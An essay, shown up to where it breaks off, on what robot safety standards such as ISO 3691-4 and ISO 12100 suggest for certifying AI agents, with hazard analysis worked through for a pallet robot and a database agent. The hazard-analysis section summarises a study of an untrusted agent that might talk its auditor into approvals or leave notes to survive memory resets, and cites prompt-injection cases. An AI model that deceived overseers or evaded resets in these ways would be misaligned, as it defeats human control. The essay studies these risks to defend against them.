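# What safety certification for autonomous mobile robots teaches about certifying agentic software

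## How mobile robots are certified, and what an AI agent is

An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is a driverless vehicle that plans its own route through a workplace. Warehouses, factories and laboratories use AMRs to carry pallets, tow carts and fetch parts, mostly in aisles where people also work. A loaded vehicle can crush someone, so manufacturers build these robots to published safety standards. The standards specify where a robot may drive, which dangers its manufacturer must control, and how it must behave near people and what tests it must pass. Safety certification, in the broad sense, means showing that a particular machine meets such a standard and the underlying law.

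AI agents raise a similar problem in software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools and credentials, such as querying a database, editing a file or paying an invoice. Companies would like to know that an agent is safe before they let it into their systems. Robot certification is a natural place to look for a method, because its engineers already deal with machines that choose their own path among people. Some of their methods may carry over to software, but others may work only because the danger from a robot is its moving mass, which a sensor can measure.

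### From fenced machines to moving ones

The older kind of driverless vehicle is the automated guided vehicle (AGV), which follows a fixed path, such as a wire or magnetic strip in the floor. If something blocks the path, an AGV typically stops, while an AMR finds a way around it. Pratt (2022), then interim chair of the American committee on mobile robots, drew roughly this distinction in *Introduction to Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* but added that it is becoming less clear. The main international standard, ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), applies to both vehicles and names each as an example of a "driverless industrial truck".

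In the 1980s, factories' standard way of dealing with dangerous robots was to fence them off, and according to Pratt, most robot systems on sale in 2022 were still designed to be fenced. Collaborative arms, which limit their own force or slow down as a person comes near, arrived in the 2010s. Some of these need no fence, but they are still bolted in one place. A fixed robot endangers only workers who walk up to it. Those workers usually intend to do something with the robot, so the employer knows whom to train.

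A mobile robot's hazard zone moves with it. The robot can come up behind someone who isn't working with it and may not have noticed it. A fixed machine's enclosure is called a "cell", and Pratt described the entire facility as the mobile robot's cell. Most of the content of the mobile robot standards covers how to protect people without a fence.

### The standards

Machinery standards come in three layers, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023) defines:

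- **Type A** standards give basic concepts and design principles for all machinery. ISO 12100, on assessing and reducing risk, is the important one here.
- **Type B** standards deal with one aspect of safety, or one sort of safeguard, across many machines. ISO 13849 covers the parts of a control system on which safety depends, and grades their reliability in performance levels from a to e.
- **Type C** standards cover one category of machine, whose members "have a similar intended use and present similar hazards". ISO 3691-4 is the type C standard for driverless trucks.

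Where a type C standard departs from a type A or B standard, type C takes precedence. The types also differ in legal weight. In the EU, a manufacturer who follows a standard on the Commission's official list gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A type A standard alone never gives the full presumption. A type B standard gives it where a type C standard, or the manufacturer's own risk assessment, shows that the solution is adequate for the machine. A type C standard gives it for everything within its scope, if the manufacturer has applied it on the basis of a risk assessment.

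General principles for managing AI risk are comparable to type A standards. They supply a vocabulary and a procedure, but a developer can follow them faithfully without anyone being able to tell whether a given product passed. Testable requirements come in type C standards, which have to be written for a category of machines with similar hazards. "AI agents" is probably too broad a category. An agent that tidies customer records and an agent that pays suppliers may run on the same model, but they can do quite different kinds of harm. A type C standard would more plausibly cover only database-maintenance agents, or only payment agents.

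ISO 3691-4 sets requirements for braking, speed control, steering, stability, load handling, emergency stops and the detection of people in the truck's path. It also specifies how to verify them and what the manufacturer must tell the user. One annex lists the significant hazards. Another sets requirements for preparing the operating zone, the area where the truck drives. These are as binding as the requirements on the truck, so even a well-built truck does not meet the standard's conditions if its operating zone is unprepared.

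The first edition of ISO 3691-4 appeared in 2020. Before that, truck makers followed EN 1525, a European standard from 1997. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles*, a guide from a German testing company, describes a change in wording between the two. EN 1525 required the equipment for detecting people to generate a signal that would enable the brakes to stop the truck, while ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. A good scanner could satisfy the old text, but a manufacturer now has to show that the scanner, the control system and the brakes work together. Rules for software could make the same change by requiring evidence that the software stops when a monitor raises an alert, rather than only that the monitor raises one.

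The US counterpart is ANSI/A3 R15.08, a series of standards from the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Part 1 (2020, reaffirmed unchanged in 2026) is for the robot's manufacturer, Part 2 (2023) is for whoever adapts and installs it at a site, and Part 3 (2026) is for the user. The series covers AMRs with or without attachments, but it covers AGVs only if they carry a robot arm.

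The two families of standards also differ in how much they settle in advance. By TÜV Rheinland's count, the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 had a table of 27 safety functions with minimum performance levels. The American R15.08 Part 1 leaves the levels to the risk assessment and includes an annex of parameters to guide the choice. A fixed table is easier to audit, but it requires the committee to know which functions matter and how badly their failure hurts people, and little of that is known for AI agents. The American approach therefore looks like the more realistic starting point for agents, though it leaves more to the judgment of the firm that wants to sell the product.

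### What ISO 3691-4 leaves out

The standard's scope is narrower than its reputation. ISO excludes, among other things:

- public roads, and "public zones", meaning spaces open to people without specific training, instruction or awareness;
- trucks that run solely on rails or other mechanical guides, and remotely controlled trucks;
- severe conditions such as freezers, extreme climates and strong magnetic fields;
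- explosive atmospheres, nuclear and military settings, and sites with special hygiene rules;
- loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid;
- hazards from noise, vibration and radiation, including laser radiation.

A manufacturer may still build a truck for conditions the standard excludes, such as a freezer, but has to work out the additional hazards without guidance from the standard and gets no presumption of conformity for them.

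The exclusion of public zones is the most revealing, because it shows that ISO 3691-4 relies partly on people knowing that driverless trucks are around and having been told how to behave. Even these people have limited protection. According to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition does not cover a person who walks towards the truck or steps sideways into its path. The manufacturer only has to demonstrate that the truck stops for someone standing still.

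ISO marked the 2023 edition for revision in December 2023, though it is still the published edition. *Industrial trucks* (2026), a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute, gives the new scope in the June 2026 draft. The draft covers machines with at least three wheels that stay stable without power, which excludes any that balance or walk. It applies to trucks "independent of their level of autonomy", meaning their type of navigation. DIN took comments on the draft until 9 September 2026.

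The draft also has a longer list of hazards that it does not cover. Relevant additions include "self-evolving behaviour or logic", with artificial intelligence as the example, and protection against corruption, which in EU machinery law means keeping accidental or deliberate tampering from making a machine dangerous. Another is the supervisory function, through which a person oversees an autonomous machine from a distance. The scope of the first exclusion is debatable, since a model whose parameters stay fixed after training does not obviously evolve. Even so, the draft excludes much of what worries people about AI agents. ISO 3691-4 provides methods for making a vehicle acceptably safe without having to certify how well it plans routes, and it contains no method for certifying a learned decision-maker.

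### Standards, declarations, certificates and the CE mark

People mean different things when they say a robot "is certified". In Europe, the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) is the law that sets essential health and safety requirements in general terms. A standard is a technical document that describes how to meet them. CEN (2023), the European standards committee, calls its edition of ISO 3691-4 "one voluntary means" of conforming to the Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1329* (2024) added that edition to the official list of standards. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard has to make the full case for the machine's safety itself.

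A declaration of conformity is the manufacturer's signed statement that a machine meets the law. After signing it, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the machine. For most machinery, including driverless trucks, the Directive lets the manufacturer assess the risks, run the tests, keep the technical file and sign the declaration alone, so a robot can carry a CE mark without any outsider having examined it. An independent test house issues a third-party certificate after examining a design or a sample against a named standard. Buyers often insist on such a certificate, and the makers of safety laser scanners usually obtain one.

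The manufacturer's declaration is stronger than it sounds, because the manufacturer is legally answerable for it and the standard behind it is specific enough for others to catch a mistake. The Commission itself found that a standard for forestry machines allowed a first access step up to 700 mm high on certain vehicles, instead of 550 mm, and concluded that the standard fell short of the law. Anyone can check a step's height with a tape measure. An AI developer that publishes the results of its own safety tests is in much the same position as a manufacturer signing a declaration. How far others can trust either one depends largely on whether outsiders can repeat the test and get a different answer.

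Sirris, a Belgian technology centre, points out that a single type C standard such as ISO 3691-4 may not cover every legal requirement, because mobile robots have to fit into existing systems. About forty type A and B standards supplement it. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Directive from January 2027 and keeps the presumption of conformity, as a draft request from the European Commission to the standards bodies confirms.

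### What an AI agent is

An AI agent has four parts. The *model* is a large language model, which takes in and produces text but can't change anything else on its own. The *tools* are functions that the surrounding program lets the model use, for example to query a database or send an email. The *credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems check before they let the agent act. The *memory* is the information kept from one step or session to the next.

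An AI agent's program and model work in a loop. The program sends the model the task, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, a single request to act on another system, written as text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The program executes the call with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or the program reaches a limit on steps or spending.

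Two features of this loop matter for safety. First, an agent's credentials limit what it can do. If its database account lacks permission to delete, the database will refuse a deletion however the model words the request. Second, everything reaches the model as text, including the contents of whatever the agent is working on, so a sentence that a customer typed into a comments box can influence the next tool call.

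An agent differs from ordinary automation much as an AMR differs from an AGV. A conventional script follows a fixed path, and a reviewer can read every step before it runs, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes. An agent can be tested in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system where mistakes do no harm, but it has to leave the sandbox to do real work, just as a robot has to leave its fenced area to deliver pallets. Outside the sandbox, the agent's actions affect people who never chose to deal with it and often do not know it exists.

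### A pallet robot and a database agent

One example is an AMR that carries pallets from a loading dock to warehouse racks. It drives at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and weighs about a tonne with its load. It crosses an aisle where staff collect orders on foot, then docks at a station close to a fixed frame. A safety laser scanner near the floor monitors the area ahead. The staff are trained and the public has no access, so the robot falls within the scope of ISO 3691-4. The main danger is that it hits someone at full speed, when its kinetic energy is ½ × 1,000 kg × (1.5 m/s)², or 1,125 joules, as much as it would gain by falling about 11 centimetres.

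An AI agent might, for example, clean up a mid-sized company's 200,000 customer records, which are full of duplicates and old addresses. The agent has tools for searching, updating, merging and deleting records, a database account that permits all of this on the customer table, and a file of notes on what it has already done. An employee describes the task in a few sentences and then turns to other work. The agent might merge two people who share a name and a date of birth, or delete a customer who still owes money. One tool call can change a single record or the entire table. The database accepts a wrong merge as valid, so the first sign of trouble may be a phone call, weeks later, from a customer who has been getting someone else's bills.

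## Hazard analysis: from a list of dangers to required safeguards

Hazard analysis means working out how a machine could hurt someone and what safeguards are needed to prevent it. It comes early in certification because people can't design or test a safeguard against a danger they haven't identified. For machinery, ISO 12100, the type A standard on risk, sets out the procedure. Its 2010 edition remains in force, though ISO (2025) has drafted a revision with new material on artificial intelligence and cyberattacks. A newer draft was open for comment until 14 September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

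The designer works through five steps in a fixed order:

1. Set the limits of the machine: its uses and users, the space it needs and its lifetime.
2. Identify the hazards within those limits.
3. Estimate the risk from each hazard, by combining the severity of the harm with its probability.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk, and repeat the process until the remaining risk is tolerable.

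### Limits and hazards

The limits cover both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO defines as unintended use that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Warehouse staff, for example, will predictably ride on the pallet robot, overload it, or step in front of it to make it stop. The designer has to plan for this misuse and for anyone else nearby. ISO's draft distinguishes between workers who know the machine's hazards, office staff who know only the site's rules, and visitors who may know neither.

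A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the robot's moving mass. A worker in the aisle is exposed to it and could be injured if the brakes fail. ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, so a wrongly merged customer record would not count. According to the draft, though, the same process can work equally well for other kinds of damage, such as damage to property. An analyst can therefore use the procedure for the database agent, but must first decide what counts as harm.

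Manufacturers of driverless trucks can look for hazards using Annex B of ISO 3691-4, a six-page list of significant hazards that TÜV Rheinland recommends as the starting point for a risk assessment. According to Axelent, a maker of machine guards, typical hazards of mobile robots include running into people, crushing them against racking or a doorway, and dropping a load on them. A stationary robot can also be dangerous if it blocks an escape route.

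The vehicle's manufacturer cannot know everything about the site. Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from a German safety-technology company, divides the process into nine steps, five for the vehicle and four for the site. Someone has to walk through the warehouse and look for blind corners, slippery floors and objects that the scanner can't detect.

A common list of hazards lets analysts start from what the industry already knows. AI agents have no type C standard, and so no agreed list of hazards.

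### Reducing risk in a fixed order

ISO 12100 does not require precise estimates of risk. In many cases only a qualitative estimate is possible, and ISO's draft advises designers to put their resources into reducing risk rather than measuring it exactly. It also warns against assuming that a risk is low because there have been few accidents. The standard is much stricter about the order in which designers try remedies.

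Inherently safe design comes first because it removes or reduces a hazard without relying on added protection. Halving the robot's speed to 0.75 m/s, for example, cuts its kinetic energy from 1,125 to 281 joules. Safeguards, such as the robot's laser scanner, come next and deal with the hazards that design can't remove. Information comes last, in the form of floor markings, instructions and training that warn people about the remaining risk. A slower robot hits less hard whatever else goes wrong, while a scanner protects people only as long as it works, and a warning helps only those who heed it.

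The same order makes sense for the database agent. Taking away its permission to delete records is a design measure. An action gateway, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules, would be a safeguard. Developers can also write "never delete a customer who owes money" into the agent's instructions. This works like a warning sign because it depends on the model following it, though it can look like a design measure because the developer writes it in advance. It is also the easiest of these measures to add, so developers may be tempted to start with it.

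### The risk graph for a collision

If a safeguard depends on a control system, the designer also has to decide how reliable that system must be. ISO 13849-1 provides a risk graph for this, a decision tree with three questions. Could the injury be serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal? Are people exposed to the hazard frequently or for long periods? Can they avoid the harm, at least under certain conditions? The designer answers as if the safeguard did not exist yet, and the answers lead to a required performance level:

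| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

For the pallet robot, the designer considers what happens if it doesn't stop for a worker in the aisle. A tonne of robot and load at walking pace can break a leg or crush someone against a rack, so the injury is serious. Exposure is frequent because staff collect orders in that aisle all day, and the standard's guidance treats exposure more often than once every 15 minutes as frequent unless there is a reason not to. Avoidance is possible because the robot is easy to see, it moves no faster than a brisk walker, and the trained staff usually have room to step aside. Together, these ratings give a required level of d.

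ISO 3691-4 also requires performance level d for personnel detection, the braking control system and the emergency stop, according to Pilz's summary of its table. So a truck manufacturer can look up the minimum instead of arguing about each branch of the risk graph.

The argument would matter because a single answer changes the result. At the docking station, a worker between the robot and the fixed frame cannot escape. If people often stand there, the graph gives e, which cuts the permitted rate of dangerous failures tenfold, from below one in a million hours to below one in ten million. If they rarely do, it gives d again. Pilz also lists load handling at only b, and warns that the risk assessment may often require more. The warning is sensible because a falling pallet can cause serious injury, for which the graph as drawn never gives less than c.

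### Random and systematic failures

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that AI developers had borrowed hardware engineering methods that don't suit their systems. The paper came from the security company Trail of Bits and reached the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026.

Hardware parts fail at random, for example through wear or radiation, and engineers can measure how often. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), they work out what would happen if each part of a system failed. Software does not wear out. A bug is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, until someone changes the design. Engineers call such failures systematic. Khlaaf concluded that counting random failures cannot establish that software is safe. Trained models are even harder to show safe, because their developers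 design how a model learns, not what it learns.

The distinction describes causes soundly, but it is less clear-cut in the failures an observer sees. If the inputs that trigger a bug arrive at a steady rate, the failures will too. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so an agent may treat the same record differently on two runs. A company could reasonably count its agent's wrong merges per thousand, and the figure would be useful for that database.

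Combining such figures, as engineers do for independent parts, can give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent gets one merge in 1,000 wrong, and a second model that checks its work misses one wrong merge in 100. If the two err independently, one merge in 100,000 will be wrong and go undetected. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it may make the same mistakes, and in the worst case the rate stays at one in 1,000. Khlaaf's conclusion therefore holds for the calculations that safety engineers most want to do, even though failures can be counted.

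Engineers of conventional safety software already work around this problem. Khlaaf described how they meet a higher reliability grade by using more rigorous development methods instead of measuring failures. But several of those methods, such as formal verification of the code, do not transfer to trained models.

Khlaaf's other main claim is that safety differs from meeting the designer's intent. Khlaaf counted "alignment", which AI researchers often use to mean making a system's goals and behaviour match human values, as an ordinary system requirement. Safety engineering adds separate safety requirements because a system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still hurt someone. For example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn, but a safety requirement forbids it to change lanes if that would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve too sharply.

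If a robot breaks a worker's leg, that is clearly a harm, whatever the warehouse owner wanted. Harm to a database is harder to separate from intent, because merging two records does damage only if somebody needed them to stay separate. The solution is probably to ask whose intent matters. An agent that merges two customers' records can give an employee exactly the tidy table they wanted while letting a stranger see one customer's bills. Khlaaf's view of alignment is also rather narrow, since human values normally include not hurting bystanders. But even an agent with excellent values can make mistakes, so it still needs a risk assessment.

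### STPA and the four kinds of unsafe action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback returns. The analyst then goes through every command, or "control action", and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the pallet robot's braking command, these are:

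- **Not given when needed:** the robot does not brake for a person.
- **Given when it causes a hazard:** the robot brakes hard under a tall load, and the load topples.
- **Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order:** the robot starts to brake when it is already too close to stop.
- **Applied for the wrong duration:** the robot releases the brake before the person has moved away.

The load toppled even though the scanner, the controller and the brakes all worked correctly, so searching for broken parts is not enough. In the last stage, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action.

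*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent. In the scenario, taken from a published safety argument, an AI company uses the agent to write code and run experiments. The company does not trust the agent, so other models and a human auditor check its work. The main fear is that the agent will leak trade secrets. Mylius listed six kinds of loss, focused on one loss and one hazard, and traced four unsafe actions to possible causes.

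Some causes were technical, such as a bug that leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset. Others were human. The agent might talk the auditor into approving something suspicious, or security staff might delay a shutdown because the company wants its research finished. The agent might also carry information past a memory reset by leaving notes for itself in files it is allowed to edit. The database agent also keeps a file of notes, so it could do the same.

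This was an exercise on paper, and the safety argument Mylius examined was a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive. No second team analysed the same scenario by another method. The study is decent evidence that STPA can identify causes in an organisation as well as in its code, but Mylius did not claim that other systematic methods would miss them. Mylius also cited a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

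### Turning hazards into rules for tool calls

The results of a hazard analysis still need something to enforce them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to produce rules that a program can check. In its example, an agent that resolves calendar conflicts can list events, change an event and send email. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works correctly.

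Doshi and colleagues listed the people affected and what each of them values, then turned each value into a loss. For example, a leak is a loss because the user values privacy, and so is a late email, because the user's coworkers value timely notice. They wrote requirements to prevent these losses in ordinary language and then made them precise. One rule restricts the flow of data: event details are private to the people attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Another rule fixes the order of tool calls, so that an email to every attendee directly follows each change to an event.

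In this design, a program outside the agent intercepts each tool call. Depending on the rules, it blocks the call, requires it, lets it through or asks the user. The rules depend on which data are private, so every tool must label the data it returns. The clause about derived data is needed because a language model can draw on everything in its input, so any email it writes after reading a private event might paraphrase that event. The strictest policy therefore blocks all email after the agent has listed the calendar's events, and a looser one hides unrelated events before the model starts writing.

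The team tested the rules on a formal model of the system in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules. When the rules were added, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify people. This guarantee holds only within the length of the search and only if the labels are correct. If the calendar mislabels the medical appointment as "public", the email goes out. The team had not yet built the intercepting program for a working agent.

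### A short STPA of the database agent

The loss to avoid is a customer's personal data reaching a stranger. One hazard that can lead to this loss is a record that mixes two people's data. In the control diagram, the employee gives the agent a task, the agent sends tool calls to the database, and the results come back the same way. The agent gets no feedback from the customer, who would probably be the first to notice that two records had been wrongly merged.

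Here are the four kinds of unsafe action for the merge command, each with a constraint to prevent it:

| Kind | Unsafe action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves a duplicate, and bills keep going to the customer's old address | The agent must list suspected duplicates it has left, and an employee reviews them |
| Given | The agent merges two people who share a name and a date of birth | The gateway refuses a merge unless another identifier, such as a tax number, also matches |
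| Wrong time or order | The agent merges records while the billing program is reading them | The gateway refuses merges during a billing run |
| Wrong duration | The agent continues a batch of merges after an employee reports a wrong match | The gateway blocks further merges as soon as the report comes in |

The second row describes a realistic case. Suppose 1,000 names among the 200,000 customers are each shared by ten people. Ten people form 45 pairs, so 45,000 pairs share a name. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, roughly two of those pairs also share a date of birth. An agent that merges records on name and date of birth will combine these people even if it applies its rule perfectly, and it will do so again on the next run. This is a systematic failure in Khlaaf's sense, and the remedy is to change the rule.

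The constraint leaves some decisions to employees, because the gateway can compare two tax numbers but can't determine whether two records describe the same person. If half the customers have no tax number on file, an employee has to decide all of those cases. Deletion is easier to constrain, because a rule against deleting anyone with an unpaid balance needs only one lookup. ISO's order of remedies also suggests trying a design measure before any gateway rule. For example, the merge tool could keep both original records so that someone can undo a mistake.

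### Working without a closed list or failure rates

An STPA covers only what the analyst has drawn. If a marketing program copies the customer table every night and nobody mentioned it, none of the constraints will cover it. A more thorough form doesn't solve this. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which language models draft the analysis. For every command, the models must fill in all four kinds of unsafe action or explain why one does not apply. The researchers had the tool analyse its own design and compared the results with eight governance principles they had derived for such tools. A pair of strong models recovered all eight, while a weaker pair recovered three. Both pairs used the same form, so a complete table can still be a poor analysis.

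The risk graph doesn't use failure rates, so the lack of them matters less at this stage. For the wrong merge, exposure is frequent because the customer's data are always in the table, and avoidance is scarcely possible because the customer doesn't know that the agent exists. The required level therefore depends only on severity, and is c if the harm is slight and e if it is serious. The same would probably be true of many agents that work unseen on other people's data.

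That question has no agreed answer for software. ISO 13849-1 distinguishes injuries that heal from injuries that don't. A merge reversed within a minute might count as slight, but nobody can undo the disclosure when a bill shows a stranger what a customer bought. Khlaaf offered a four-grade severity scale that includes errors affecting many individuals, but left estimating likelihood to future research. A sample entry in the paper, on biased output from a language model, gives a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in ten, a range too wide to be of much use in deciding whether a safeguard is good enough.

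### Attackers

ISO's draft excludes illegal misuse of a machine from the risk assessment, except for cyber threats that could affect safety. It treats a security breach as something that can trigger existing hazards, not as a new hazard. This is reasonable for the pallet robot, since an intruder can make it drive into someone but can't give it new ways to cause harm. It is also reasonable for the database agent, provided the analyst starts from everything the credentials permit, not just the mistakes the model seems likely to make.

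Sequences of permitted actions need the same attention. Doshi and colleagues cited a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them. In the customer database, someone could use a comments box to ask the agent to merge another person's record with their own.

Attackers also make estimates of likelihood unreliable. If a filter catches 99% of malicious comments, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and attackers can learn from each refusal. The risk graph has no branch for a person who is trying to cause the accident. STPA is better suited to attacks because it defines a hazard as a state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, so the analyst does not have to estimate how probable a planted comment is. The rule about matching tax numbers works whether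 the agent is confused or manipulated, unless the attacker can enter the victim's tax number in their own record.

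## Operating zones: where a system may act, and under what limits

A hazard analysis identifies the safeguards a robot needs, but the same robot can be safe in a wide aisle and dangerous in a narrow one. ISO 3691-4 therefore divides the floor into zones and sets conditions for each. Someone has to classify every part of the site before the robot drives there.

### The four zones

ISO defines an operating zone as a "defined area in which a truck operates". Signs, floor markings, fences or the robot's navigation system can mark its edge. In an ordinary operating zone, people must have room to get out of the way. A gap at least 0.5 m wide and 2.1 m high must separate each side of the robot's path from the nearest fixed structure, which is enough room for most adults to stand in while the robot passes. The path includes everything the robot and its load sweep over, so a pallet that sticks out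 narrows the gap.

Some parts of an operating zone can't meet this condition. Magazino, a German robot maker, reproduces the 2023 wording in its operating instructions. An area becomes an "operating hazard zone" if it has too little clearance or if personnel detection can't protect it. Signs or, preferably, floor markings must show where it is. The robot must keep to a set speed there and give extra sound or light warnings.

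The other two zones are enclosed. A restricted zone admits only authorised people, whom the employer has designated and trained on the specific hazards. No one is allowed in a confined zone.

| Zone | Who may be there | Clearance and detection | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Staff who know about the robots | Full clearance, detection active | Rated speed |
| Operating hazard | The same staff, warned by markings | Too little clearance, or detection can't protect people | Reduced, for example to 0.3 m/s |
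| Restricted | Authorised people only | Too little clearance, and detection can't protect people | Higher speeds only under extra conditions |
| Confined | Nobody | Guards at least 2.1 m high, detection optional | Any |

The robot has less to detect in zones that fewer people can enter. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, similarly sorts company premises into areas open to the public, areas with limited access and areas with no access. The confined zone is a fairly recent addition to the truck standards. According to TÜV Rheinland, EN 1525 had only restricted and hazard zones.

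Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) reports that the standard's current edition sets out when robots may drive faster in restricted zones. The operator has to analyse the hazards in detail and add suitable protective measures.

Zones are also a rather crude safeguard. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* points out that current practice applies speed limits in shared areas even when nobody is there. A confined zone removes only the danger to people. A robot that docks too fast behind a fence can still wreck an expensive machine, so it needs speed control and a parking brake there too.

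### One pair of rows from the standard

Annex A has a table that turns these definitions into limits. Each row starts with the clearances and the state of the personnel detection, and ends with the maximum speed and the required type of zone. TÜV Rheinland reproduces two rows from the 2020 edition:

| | Detection active | Detection muted |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance on each side and ahead | More than 500 mm | More than 500 mm |
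| Maximum speed | Rated speed | 0.3 m/s |
| Zone | Operating | Operating hazard |
| Floor marking or extra warnings | Not required | Required |
| Stop device within reach (600 mm) | Not required | Not required |

The first column describes the pallet robot in a wide aisle with its scanner on, at performance level d. It may drive at its rated speed of 1.5 m/s. The second column describes the same robot in an equally spacious place with its detection muted (deliberately and temporarily suspended). It must slow to a fifth of its rated speed, and floor markings or some other warning must alert people.

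Those requirements make sense in terms of the risk graph. A robot and load weighing one tonne together have 45 joules of kinetic energy at 0.3 m/s, compared with 1,125 at 1.5 m/s, so a collision is less severe. The robot is also easier to avoid because it takes 3.3 seconds to cover a metre instead of 0.7. Markings reduce exposure by keeping people away. Clearance still matters at low speed because a slow robot can keep pushing, and someone with a wall behind them cannot back away.

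Muting is common at docking stations because a scanner that stops the robot for every nearby object would also stop it for the dock. *General safety precautions*, from the Danish robot maker MiR, warns that a person standing next to a robot during muting could be hit. It tells customers to mark docking areas with visible tape and to instruct staff not to stand there while a robot docks.

The pallet robot's docking station is harder, because the fixed frame removes the clearance both rows assume. The rule Magazino quotes requires detection to stay active if people have no escape route at least 0.5 m wide and 2.1 m high. The scanner's field must reach within 180 mm of the surrounding objects, which presumably leaves too little space for anyone to stand undetected.

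### A person in the aisle

Pilz illustrates these rules with a robot that delivers material along an aisle at one side of a production hall. The aisle is wide enough for 500 mm of clearance on each side, so it counts as an ordinary operating zone and the robot drives at full speed. If a person walks in, what the robot may do depends on where they stand.

Suppose the aisle is 2.6 m wide, the robot is 1 m wide, and a person takes up 0.5 m. To pass the person at full clearance, the robot needs 2 m: 1 m for its own width, 0.5 m between it and the person, and 0.5 m between it and the wall.

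| Where the person stands | Free width on the wider side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 1.05 m | The robot must stop |
| Right against one side | 2.1 m | The robot can pass with full clearance |
| At a machine, 0.3 m out from the production side | 1.8 m | The robot can pass only 0.3 m from the wall |

In the second case, getting past may require the robot to slow down and shrink its protective field, the area in which any object triggers a stop. Someone has to verify that it switches fields and speeds correctly. The navigation software that finds the way around is not safety-rated, so the safety argument can't depend on it.

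In the third case, the robot would pass between 100 and 500 mm from the wall. Pilz concludes that the wall side must then be an operating hazard zone, with warnings, signs and a speed limit of 1.2 m/s. The robot cannot make that change itself when it meets someone, so the site's planners have to foresee the situation and put up the signs. Otherwise, the robot has to wait.

Pilz leaves this choice to the project team. Along a 50-metre aisle, the slower limit would lengthen each trip from about 33 seconds to 42. If a person blocks the aisle for 30 seconds on one trip in five, waiting adds an average of 6 seconds per trip, so keeping the higher speed and stopping when necessary would be better. In a busier aisle, the hazard zone with its slower limit would be the better choice.

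In all of these cases, permission depends on the combination of the space around the robot, its speed, and whether its detection is working. A robot rated for 1.5 m/s may not drive at that speed past a wall 0.3 m away, and a working scanner doesn't make up for missing markings.

### Preparing the site

The robot's protection also depends on how people have prepared the building. The safety scanner on Magazino's robot is 12 cm above the floor. It can't detect a shelf that sticks out at chest height, so the customer has to mark the shelf's position at scanner height, for example with a strip of sheet metal. The floor has to be level, clean and strong enough for a robot that can weigh a tonne. If the floor changes significantly after the robot enters service, the customer must contact the manufacturer, who may have to lower the robot's maximum speed.

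With most mobile robots, a customer can mark hazards such as loading docks and stairs as forbidden areas on the robot's map. Omron's *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* recommends this but says it isn't enough, because a robot that has lost track of its position may drive into a forbidden area without recognising it. The customer must always install a physical barrier as well. The barrier must be strong enough to stop a fully loaded robot at top speed, be visible to the scanner, and go all the way around the hazard. Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* (2019), for a smaller robot, explains that the robot could otherwise drive through a gap or around the end.

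### Operational design domains

Engineers of self-driving cars use a related idea, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions under which an automated system should work properly, such as the type of road, the weather and the time of day. Unlike an operating zone, which is a particular piece of floor, an ODD covers conditions that could occur anywhere. Mobile robots have something like an ODD in their manuals. Magazino's robot, for instance, is for industrial sites closed to untrained people, with temperatures from 10 to 35 °C, humidity up to 95% and load carriers of up to 20 kg.

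Khlaaf proposed extending ODDs to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that most AI audits test a model's general properties without stating what the model is for, and that nobody can assess every risk of a model that people might use for anything. Aviation authorities, by comparison, approve a particular design against particular requirements. A developer whose model has many uses would therefore need a risk assessment for each use.

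Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories, and the analyst must consider all of them even where no risk is apparent:

- **Application:** the field of use, such as finance, law or health.
- **Users and agents:** the people who use, build, supervise or appear in the system, and what any human supervisor is there to do.
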